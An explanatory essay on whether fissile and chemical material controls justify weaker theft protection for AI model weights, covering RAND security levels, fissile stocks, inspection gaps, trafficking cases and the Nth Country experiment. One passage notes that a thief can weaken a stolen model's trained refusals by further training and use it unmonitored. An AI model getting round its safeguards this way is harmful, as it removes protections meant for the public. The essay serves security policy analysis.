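# Nuclear and chemical material controls and the case for securing AI model weights

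## What is the argument, and what does it have to show?

Nuclear and chemical weapons depend on materials that governments watch closely. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice mostly highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A chemical weapon needs precursors, the chemicals used to make the toxic agent. Material controls are the laws, treaties, inspections and physical barriers that limit who can get these materials. They predate today's AI systems by decades.

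A newer concern is that an AI model could supply the expertise a would-be weapon maker lacks, and that someone might steal such a model to use it without restrictions. Strong protection against theft is expensive, so a developer has to decide which of a model's dangerous abilities justify it. Some developers and analysts hold that help with nuclear or chemical weapons adds less risk than help with biological weapons, because the attacker would still have to obtain the material. If they are right, nuclear and chemical abilities should rarely determine how well a developer guards a model. The argument depends on facts about uranium stocks, the chemical trade and state weapons programmes, each of which needs checking.

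### What a thief gains

The asset to protect is a file of model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. The weights carry most of what the training achieved. A 2024 study of weight theft by the research organisation RAND, which gave the field much of its vocabulary, focuses on them because they combine everything costly about a model: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. The study cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights pays only this running cost.

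Theft also ends the developer's control. A company that offers a model over the internet uses several model safeguards: it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users type and what the model returns, and monitors accounts for misuse. The filters and monitoring run on the company's own computers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can weaken them with further training. RAND describes the result as use "without restrictions or monitoring", and considers it quite feasible for anyone who has the computing power to run the model and knows its basic design. The developer also can't recall a stolen copy. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

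How much the theft of an AI model matters for weapons depends on uplift, which is how much the model increases an attacker's chance of success, or the harm done, compared with the other tools available. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes an early Anthropic safety policy that measured risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. By that measure, a model that explains a reaction no better than a library book gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. The baseline for theft is higher because it also includes the same model with its safeguards in place, rival companies' products, and models that anyone can download. Weight security, meaning the measures that protect weights from theft, can prevent only the uplift that a stolen model would give beyond all of these.

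### Five levels of protection and their price

RAND grades weight security on a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which it developed using interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Security level | What it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
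| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Determined criminal groups and insiders | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

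The scale is still in use. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted it to the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to protect than a file. But RAND states explicitly that the levels do not determine how much security a given model needs. Deciding that requires a separate argument about risk.

The lower levels consist largely of good commercial practice, such as prompt software updates, strong authentication and fewer people with access. At SL4 the developer has to assume the attacker knows of software flaws that nobody else has found. It therefore stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, builds limits on outgoing data into the equipment, and uses four independent layers of defence. RAND expects this to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than anything below it. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights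 must be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since drafted requirements for that top level. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Systems that handle the weights would sit in sealed enclaves, each inside a single facility, and no code would run there until the developer had tested and signed it. A physical cap on outgoing data would keep a thief from extracting a file as large as the weights even if other defences failed. The cap would also slow the developer, who would have to use encrypted physical media for large transfers between enclaves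 and might be unable to train one model across distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues want companies that would like the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 to begin now, partly because chip makers need years to build in the necessary protections.

Karnofsky, by then working on safety policy at Anthropic, was blunter in a personal post of February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He saw no plausible way to secure weights against state-backed programmes within about two years without pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic (2026) likewise conceded that the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. Specialists also disagree about how much protection the spending would provide. Some of RAND's interviewees thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every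 attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Costs on this scale need a strong justification. In 2024, Karnofsky proposed that a protective measure should reduce expected damage by more than it costs, counting the AI benefits it delays as a cost. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. The argument from material controls is, in effect, that nuclear and chemical uplift from stolen weights will seldom pass a test like this.

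### The argument in steps

1. A working weapon requires knowledge, material and a means of delivery, all together.
2. An AI model supplies mainly knowledge.
3. For nuclear and chemical weapons, access to controlled material is a tighter limit than knowledge.
4. Stolen weights therefore add little to the risk of a nuclear or chemical attack.
5. Nuclear and chemical capabilities should therefore rarely set the security level for a model's weights.

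The argument depends on the attacker needing material, knowledge and a means of delivery together. Suppose, for illustration, that a terrorist group has one chance in a thousand of obtaining the material. Its chance of completing a weapon then cannot exceed one in a thousand, even with perfect advice. Good advice might help much more if the group already had the material but had no idea how to use it. The value of knowledge therefore depends on what else the attacker has, and the scarcest input, which could also be delivery, limits the chance of success.

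Even if scarce material caps a group's chance of success, an AI adviser could still raise that chance. A group that starts out ignorant might become ten times as likely to succeed and still have less than a one in a thousand chance. Whether that increase counts as "little" depends on the harm a success would do, and a nuclear explosion in a city would do a great deal. The argument therefore has to show both that material is a tighter limit than knowledge and that this limit keeps the chance of success low enough to offset the size of the disaster.

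The argument is only against paying for SL4 or SL5 on nuclear or chemical grounds. A developer can accept all five steps and still train its public model to refuse questions about nuclear weapons, because refusals and filters cost far less than an isolated data centre.

### Who reasons this way

The central premise has clear support for nuclear weapons. In *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reported on its workshops with nuclear security experts. It wrote that "the principal bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material", and suggested that effort might do more good at nuclear facilities than on the capabilities of AI models.

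Carter Musheno reaches a similar view in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a summer 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He writes that an AI model "may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material." (Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope U-235.) Musheno pictures an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. The rungs are money, equipment, expertise, materials and people. AI can add some of them, but the attacker can't reach the gate while others are missing. He therefore wants evaluators to ask how much risk a model adds for a specified actor, and which physical constraints remain, before they call an impressive skill dangerous.

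The idea predates both publications. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, contrasted language models, which were spreading easily, with uranium and plutonium, which are rare, heavily regulated and internationally monitored. A forum essay, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, generalises the point by separating weapons whose cost lies mostly in expertise from those whose cost lies mostly in physical materials. If expertise became free, the first kind would become cheap, but a nuclear programme would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing.

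The evidence is different for chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum's statement covers only nuclear material. CSIS finds physical chokepoints in both chemistry and biology, which gives no reason to treat the two differently. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) considers the opposite hypothesis, that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser and so greatly increase the number of people able to produce chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky listed six AI capabilities that might justify costly protection, of which two concern chemical or biological weapons and none concerns nuclear weapons. *AI and Cheap Weapons* uses a chemical case to illustrate the importance of expertise. It attributes the poor quality of the sarin that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released in the Tokyo subway to a lack of understanding rather than a lack of resources.

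These writers tend to group chemical weapons with biological ones and treat nuclear weapons separately, whereas the argument depends on grouping chemical weapons with nuclear ones. The evidence does not yet compel either grouping. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk from chemical and biological weapons, given the practical barriers to making them.

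The conclusion that weights need less protection because material is scarce is also a further inference, since neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Musheno discusses what security level a developer should choose.

### Three ways it can fail

The material may not be scarce. A substance can be on a control list and still be easy to get, and the third step is an empirical claim about stockpiles, locks, licences and trade. It could be true of plutonium and false of a chemical that ordinary factories use in bulk. Where material is easy to get, knowledge or delivery is what limits an attacker, and an AI model that supplies knowledge could matter a good deal.

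AI may also help the attacker obtain the material. The illustration above left this out by holding the chance of acquiring material fixed while knowledge improved. The Frontier Model Forum, in the same document where it calls material the bottleneck, says new AI capabilities may help malicious actors get past barriers that have made nuclear material hard to acquire. If so, the model raises the limit that material places on the attacker's chance of success, as well as bringing the attacker closer to that limit. How much it raises the limit depends on whether the barrier is missing information or guards, walls and inspectors, which better information does not remove.

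Whoever steals the weights may also have the material already. Musheno stresses that the same model can create very different levels of risk for a novice and for a state-led programme that has already completed many of the steps towards a weapon. The obvious example is a threshold state, which has no nuclear weapons but has, or could soon build, the means to produce fissile material. The input such a state lacks might be expertise, which the weights supply.

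This last possibility bears on SL4 and SL5, the expensive levels of RAND's scale, which are meant to stop states. SL3 covers well-resourced terrorist organisations, so a developer who feared only such groups would have little reason to go further, unless a more skilled thief might pass the weights on to them. The argument would spare developers the cost of SL4 and SL5, but the attackers those levels address include governments with enrichment plants or a large chemical industry of their own.

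## How hard is it to get fissile material?

An attacker can either make fissile material or take it from someone who has it. Making it requires industrial plants that only governments, and companies working under them, have built. Taking it means getting past a state's guards and inventory checks. Both routes are hard, and the argument's third step, that material limits an attacker more tightly than knowledge does, depends on that.

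### Making it

Uranium straight from the mine can't fuel a bomb. Only 0.7 percent of it is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Nearly all the rest is U-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't separate the two. Enrichment plants instead use the small difference in mass between them. Today they usually do this with long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges, each step raising the share of U-235 a little. A typical power reactor runs on uranium with 3.5 to 5 percent U-235. Uranium is considered highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and weapons-grade usually means 90 percent or more. Enrichment is difficult and expensive enough to be the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons, according to the Union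 of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside nuclear reactors, where some of the U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. It stays mixed into the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. The United States developed reprocessing for its wartime weapons programme, and some of the plutonium went into the Nagasaki bomb. Someone who stole used fuel would still need a reprocessing plant, so counts of weapon-usable plutonium include only separated plutonium.

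The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, spent far more on producing fissile material than on designing weapons. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, or $21.6 billion in 1996 money. Of the $1.89 billion, $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, $390 million to Hanford, which produced plutonium, and $74 million to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed and assembled the weapons. Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear weapons, gives these shares as 63, 21 and 4 percent. The two production sites together cost about 21 times as much as the laboratory. Having a finished design at the start would have saved the project the 4 percent spent at Los Alamos and perhaps part of another 4 percent that went to general research.

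The comparison has limits. Oak Ridge ran plants based on three different enrichment methods at once because the wartime programme couldn't wait to learn which worked best. A programme using modern centrifuges would not have to repeat that. Spending is also a poor measure of difficulty, since Los Alamos was cheap partly because it relied mainly on a small number of exceptional scientists. And building an enrichment plant takes a great deal of engineering knowledge, which is one reason an AI model might help a state more than a terrorist group.

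The conclusion about production is still fairly safe for a non-state group. Stanev and Fetter's *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* describes production as difficult for states and out of reach for even the best-equipped terrorists. That leaves theft or purchase. But a group that stole its material would skip the kind of work done at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which took 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Los Alamos took 4 percent, about a quarter of the remainder, so design and assembly, where expert advice could help, would make up a much larger part of the group's task.

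### How much counts as a bomb's worth

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses a unit called the significant quantity. Its 2022 glossary, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". A copy of the agency's table held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (HEU). The uranium figure counts only the U-235 isotope, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment and 125 kg at 20 percent.

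The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty against nuclear theft, reserves its strictest protection requirements for "Category I" material, which starts at 5 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium. US rules use the same thresholds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* (special nuclear material) ranks material by its potential for direct use in a clandestine explosive.

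Category I starts at a fifth of a significant quantity for uranium and a quarter for plutonium because the two measures have different purposes. Inspectors use significant quantities to check whether a government has diverted enough material for a bomb from its declared peaceful programme. These amounts include what a weapon maker would lose in converting and machining the material, so they are larger than the mass strictly needed for a bomb. Site operators must apply the heaviest protection to Category I material. If that duty began only at a full significant quantity, thieves could collect that much from several lightly guarded stores.

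### How much exists, and who has it

The world has a great deal of fissile material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates how much there was at the beginning of 2025. The last row of the table is calculated from these estimates and assumes an average enrichment of 90 percent for HEU.

| | HEU | Separated plutonium |
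|---|---|---|
| World stock | about 1,240 tonnes | about 570 tonnes |
| In weapons or available for them | about 1,100 tonnes | about 140 tonnes |
| Not available for weapons | about 140 tonnes | about 430 tonnes |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | about 8 tonnes | about 165 tonnes |
| World stock in significant quantities | about 45,000 | about 71,000 |

Some of the HEU is less than 90 percent enriched, so 45,000 is probably a little high. Even so, a thief would need only a tiny fraction of what exists. One significant quantity of plutonium is about 1/71,000 of the world's stock.

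A few countries hold most of the stock, however. Countries without nuclear weapons own about 4 tonnes of HEU and 47 tonnes of plutonium, under 3 percent of the total, and 44.4 tonnes of that plutonium belongs to Japan. Russia has about 88 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons and the United States has 38.4 tonnes, while no other country has more than about 6. Britain and France hold the largest civilian stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the separated plutonium in Britain at 140.9 tonnes, of which Japan owns almost 22.

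Efforts to reduce these stocks have stalled. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. Moving material from government vaults to private fuel companies may spread it across more sites, each of which needs guarding. In October 2025 Russia formally left its plutonium disposition agreement with the United States, under which it had promised not to use 25 tonnes of former weapons plutonium for military purposes. India and Pakistan are still producing material for military use, and the panel believes Israel is too.

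### The controls and their gaps

Under IAEA safeguards (which are separate from the safeguards AI developers apply to models), a state reports its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and inspectors visit to check the reports. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in the previous year, at over 1,400 facilities, and had drawn conclusions about 179 states.

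Most weapon-usable material is nevertheless outside international inspection. The treaty system requires comprehensive inspection only in countries without nuclear weapons, and those countries own very little of the stock. Of the 140 tonnes of HEU not available for weapons, only the 4 tonnes in those countries and 3.8 tonnes in France are under international safeguards. Euratom, the European Union's inspectorate, covers the French material. The table's figure of 165 tonnes of plutonium probably also overstates the amount under inspection, because it includes 15 tonnes in Russia that a 1997 agreement opens to American monitoring. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks it unlikely that the United States is carrying out inspections there now.

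Inspectors also don't guard the material. They can report a loss after it happens if the records are accurate enough to reveal it, but records of inventories this large often aren't. Stanev and Fetter point out that the United States made or acquired 111,700 kg of plutonium and can account for about 109,300 kg. The difference of 2,400 kg equals 300 significant quantities. Nobody has evidence that any of it was stolen, and the likely explanation is overestimated production or underestimated waste. But an inventory with an error that large could not reveal the theft of 8 kg.

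The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material applies only to material in peaceful use. It originally dealt mainly with material in international transport, but a 2005 amendment extended it to material that countries use, store or move at home. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also obliges every country to provide "appropriate effective" security for any nuclear material it holds. Neither text creates an inspectorate to test that security, and each government decides what counts as adequate.

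Export controls are meant to make fissile material harder to produce. The governments that can supply enrichment and reprocessing equipment coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the group's criteria, in a copy published by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), members should not authorise the transfer of enrichment or reprocessing plants unless the buyer belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, complies fully with it, and is not the subject of an unresolved IAEA finding that it has broken its inspection agreement. These guidelines do not bind anyone outside the group. They can delay a government that wants to make its own material, but they do not affect the 1,800 tonnes that already exist.

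The stocks in weapons programmes, which total about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and plutonium, are subject to none of this international oversight. The armed forces and ministries of nine countries guard them. Outsiders mostly can't verify how good that protection is, though it may well be the best in the world.

### Inspection in Iran

Inspection can fail quickly even where it applies in full, as it did in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of that month. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. The agency's last estimate was that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent on 13 June 2025. That uranium contains up to about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and would need further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

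By November 2026 the agency still could not say where this material was or what condition it was in. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a restricted IAEA report dated 13 November. Besides the HEU, inspectors could not locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Iran says it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

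Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to any other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. The agency has never inspected one enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and a visit was due the next day, but the attacks prevented it. The agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

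None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. The 440.9 kg figure is for a day in June 2025 and is not a current inventory, which Libnanews makes clear and much other coverage does not. But the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of unirradiated HEU within about a month. It reminded Iran of this goal at the end of July 2025 (IAEA, 2026), and well over a year later it had still not seen the stock. A threshold state may therefore already have the material it needs, and outsiders may not know whether it does. A terrorist group, by contrast, would have to take the uranium from the Iranian government.

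### What thieves have actually obtained

The IAEA also collects reports of nuclear and radioactive material outside official control. Its Incident and Trafficking Database listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14 percent of them involved nuclear material of any kind, including natural uranium, so the total doesn't measure trade in bomb material, though it is often quoted as if it did. Most lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which are dangerous but can't produce a nuclear explosion. The agency linked 359 incidents to likely trafficking or malicious use.

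Cases involving HEU or plutonium are much rarer. The IAEA (2019) counted 12 trafficking incidents with HEU and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2018, excluding plutonium in neutron sources and smoke detectors. Another 18 HEU incidents were unrelated to trafficking, and some of those were shipments of contaminated scrap metal.

Stanev and Fetter used a separate database and found 21 publicly reported seizures from 1992 to 2015, with a total of 19.35 kg of HEU and 0.37 kg of plutonium. Even if all the HEU had been pure U-235, it would have been less than one significant quantity. The table shows some of the larger cases. The amount for the Moscow case comes from a table of IAEA-confirmed incidents compiled by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, and the other amounts come from the University of Milan's list of smuggling cases, *Contrabbando nucleare*. The last column is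 calculated from these amounts.

| Place and year | Material | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg HEU (90%) | 5% |
| Andreeva Guba, 1993 | 1.8 kg HEU (36%) | 3% |
| Murmansk, 1993 | 4.5 kg HEU (20%) | 4% |
| St Petersburg, 1994 | 2.97 kg HEU (90%) | 11% |
| Munich, 1994 | 0.36 kg plutonium | 5% |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.73 kg HEU (87.7%) | 10% |
| Moscow, 1995 | 1.7 kg HEU | at most 7% |

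A buyer who acquired every lot in the table would still have less than half of a significant quantity. No single lot reaches the Category I threshold. The cases all date from the years after the Soviet Union collapsed. The IAEA dates the latest kilogram-scale seizure to 1994. The Moscow arrest came in June 1995, but *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, places that theft in May 1994. Later seizures were tiny, such as 18 grams in Georgia in 2010 and 4.4 grams in Moldova in 2011.

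Most of the people involved were amateurs. The IAEA describes the typical trafficking case as opportunistic, badly planned and usually motivated by money, although a few better-organised groups have appeared in the past decade. Genuine buyers were also hard to find, and in Munich the customers were undercover German police.

### What the seizures don't show

Seizure records cover only the material that authorities caught, and the IAEA's list, which relies on voluntary reporting, has gaps. In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn (2012) counted about 20 well-documented thefts, including the Podolsk case and two from Russian naval facilities in 1993 that the states concerned had not confirmed to the agency. He added that the US government considers a significant number of further cases confirmed in its classified records. None of the owners of the recovered material had reported it missing, according to Harvard's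 Belfer Center, and most seizures came about by luck. Together, these facts suggest that neither inventories nor police would reliably detect a theft.

Stanev and Fetter tried to estimate how much material was still outside control. If the authorities have recovered an amount *r* and an amount *x* is still missing, the recovered fraction is *r*/(*r* + *x*). The authorities have recovered about 20 kg, but nobody knows what fraction of the total that is. Someone with no information about the fraction could treat every value between zero and one as equally likely. The probability that *x* is less than some amount *X* is then *X*/(*X* + *r*), which gives a 50 percent chance that less than 20 kg is missing and a 75 percent chance that less than 60 kg is missing.

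They then replaced the assumption of complete ignorance with seizure rates from other black markets. Authorities seize roughly 6 to 16 percent of heroin in the United States, 24 to 43 percent of cocaine, and 4 to 19 percent of poached African ivory. If they seize a similar share of smuggled nuclear material, the even-odds estimate rises to between 65 and 95 kg, and there is a 10 percent chance that more than 180 to 320 kg is missing. A second method used the year-to-year variation in seizures of all radioactive materials around the Black Sea, and suggested that police catch about 15 percent. Based on several such calculations, they estimated that 90 to 250 kg is outside control, enough for up to ten weapons.

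They call the uncertainties in this figure very large and the result preliminary. The comparison with heroin assumes a regular trade with real customers, whereas some nuclear smugglers stole first and looked for a buyer afterwards. The missing material may also be scattered in small lots. A buyer would need nine or ten consignments like the one from St Petersburg to reach a significant quantity, and each purchase would risk discovery by the police. But smugglers sometimes claim that their samples come from larger stocks. The Moldovan group said it could supply 9 kg, and officials there believed that members still at large had 1 kg. The estimate is best taken as a reason not to assume that the missing amount is zero.

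Security at the sites has sometimes been very poor. In the early 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission had no rules on how private companies should protect weapon-usable material, because it assumed they would look after anything so valuable. Bunn describes an official photograph of canisters containing 48 kg of HEU on an unguarded trolley at an airport. The commission imposed its first requirements in 1970, but they were weak, and it introduced stronger ones only after the 1972 attack on the Munich Olympics. By 2012 the US Department of Energy was spending about $1.8 billion a year on security, most of it for weapons and weapon-usable material.

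Other countries were slower. Between 2005 and 2010, an American team visited a foreign site with a Category I quantity of HEU and found no perimeter fence, no intrusion sensors and no cameras to help guards assess an alarm. In 2007, two armed teams attacked Pelindaba in South Africa, where the government stored hundreds of kilograms of HEU. One team reached the emergency control centre and shot a worker. Both teams left without taking any uranium, but the site's security forces never engaged them. These cases show that security could be very weak even at sites known to be dangerous. Bunn blames complacency, saying that managers are about equally satisfied with their security whatever measures they have in place. Both examples are at least fourteen years old, and the IAEA has since recorded a continued decline in incidents with nuclear material.

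Two cases come closer to a bomb's worth than anything in the table. In 1998 thieves tried to take 18.5 kg of HEU from a facility in Russia's Chelyabinsk region. They failed, but that amount is nearly equal to all the HEU that police seized in 23 years. In the mid-1960s, the records of NUMEC, a private nuclear company in Pennsylvania, appeared to show that hundreds of kilograms of HEU were missing. Bunn doubts that anyone will ever know for certain what happened, but he thinks the balance of evidence favours theft by the company's senior managers on behalf of Israel.

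According to Bunn, insiders were involved in all the known thefts of HEU and plutonium, and an AI model can't directly supply that kind of access. So the scarcity claim has good support for terrorist groups. No such group is publicly known to have held even one significant quantity, and these groups can't make their own material. But the barrier is only as strong as the guards at the weakest site, and one theft on the scale attempted in Chelyabinsk would remove most of the barrier for whoever received the material. If Bunn is right about NUMEC, the one theft that did yield many bombs' worth of uranium supplied a government.

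## What could an AI model add for a group that has no fissile material?

A group without fissile material must first obtain it and then turn it into a working weapon. The obvious worry about AI is that a model might help with the second step by explaining weapon design to people who don't understand it. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory tested how far people could get with public knowledge alone.

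### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts were writing about the "Nth country", meaning the next one to do so. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with new doctorates to design a "credible" nuclear weapon without using any secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US government documents, has compiled the surviving records.

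David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical support, but they had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their oversight committee only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer by looking surprised.

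The laboratory had expected the experiment to last a year, but it took about three years and, by the laboratory's count, three man-years of work. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966 and submitted the design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Part of the delay came from their decision to pursue the harder of two basic approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They acknowledged that they could have completed the other much sooner. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results than interesting physics.

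Dobson and Selden did not learn whether they had succeeded until after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, then told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

That verdict concerned a paper design, and nobody built the device. The US Department of Energy has also blacked out the report's conclusions about how practicable the design was, so outsiders cannot check the laboratory's claim that the design was a success. The physicists were designing for a country, which they assumed had explosives plants, workshops and its own plutonium production. They estimated that the plutonium facilities would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. They called the plutonium the major expense of the weapon.

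Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done the same. Livermore selected its researchers strictly, and he put these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He also rejected the popular idea that the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. He argued that even official blueprints would convey much less than the understanding behind them. The National Security Archive connects this remark with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. The experiment hardly tested tacit knowledge, because the participants never had to make anything.

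The result supports the argument from material controls in one respect. If public sources were good enough in 1967, design secrets can't have been the main thing keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that Manhattan Project scientists already understood that the bomb had no essential secret, and that the later control system concentrated on material.

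But the experiment also showed that using public knowledge took three years of work by unusually able people. An AI model that could do much of the reading and calculation might shorten that work, or let less able people do it. Decades later, Selden thought a terrorist group could develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Of those two requirements, a model might supply the technical ability.

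### Could terrorists build a device from stolen material?

Specialists have argued for decades about whether terrorists could build a nuclear bomb. *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (Bunn and Wier, 2006) concluded that a capable and well-organised group with enough fissile material might well be able to make at least a crude one, even without direct help from a nuclear-armed state. The paper cited government studies that had repeatedly reached the same view, but it also called such an attack one of the hardest that terrorists could attempt. The available evidence suggested that Al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the best-financed groups to have pursued nuclear weapons, had not put together the abilities they needed.

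Bunn and Wier were responding to critics who thought it practically impossible for terrorists to build a bomb. Karl-Heinz Kamp, a leading critic, had argued that if Iraq had struggled to build one with all its resources, a small group would hardly find it easier. The security chief of Russia's atomic energy agency said that terrorists could not make an explosive device even if they had the material. Bunn and Wier replied that Iraq had spent its billions trying to produce fissile material, which a group with stolen material would not have to do. They quoted a US Department of Defense estimate that producing the material accounts for 90 percent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. They also thought the critics had in mind the kind of weapon a government wants, which is safe, reliable and small enough for a missile or an aircraft. A terrorist group might accept a single device that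 was none of these things.

This reply is convincing against Kamp's comparison with Iraq, but it doesn't show that the remaining work is easy, since even ten percent of the difficulty of a national weapons programme could be too much for a small group. Stolen material may be in the wrong form, for example, and Bunn and Wier accept that processing it would be a further hurdle.

Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) emphasises how many steps a plot must complete, from acquiring the material and producing a weapon to moving it to the target and setting it off. Levi said when he presented the book at the Wilson Center that defenders need to stop the plotters only once, because the plotters must succeed at every stage. He calls this the Murphy's Law of nuclear terrorism. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear the attacker but don't panic*, Levi thinks worst-case analysis has made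 the nuclear terrorist "ten feet tall", when a realistic one has limited resources, fears failure and makes mistakes.

William Potter's review, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, places Levi, who doesn't think construction is impossible, in the middle of a wide range of expert opinion. Most specialists accept the US National Research Council's judgement that terrorists could make a crude weapon from highly enriched uranium without a state's help. They disagree much more about how skilled and how large the group would have to be. One well-known article imagined terrorists assembling a bomb on an isolated farm, and Potter reports Levi's reply that experienced farmers are hard to find.

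Other doubts concern how much terrorists want nuclear weapons. In *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn and Wier (2005) write that before the attacks of September 2001, many experts expected terrorists to seek large audiences rather than large numbers of dead. They count this view among their myths, though they allow that each myth contains some truth. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that terrorist groups had shown only limited desire to acquire nuclear weapons and had made even less progress toward acquiring them. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2006 review essay in the *Journal of Conflict Studies*, said that two books of the time had "greatly exaggerated" the danger of a terrorist-built device, but that the danger was not insignificant.

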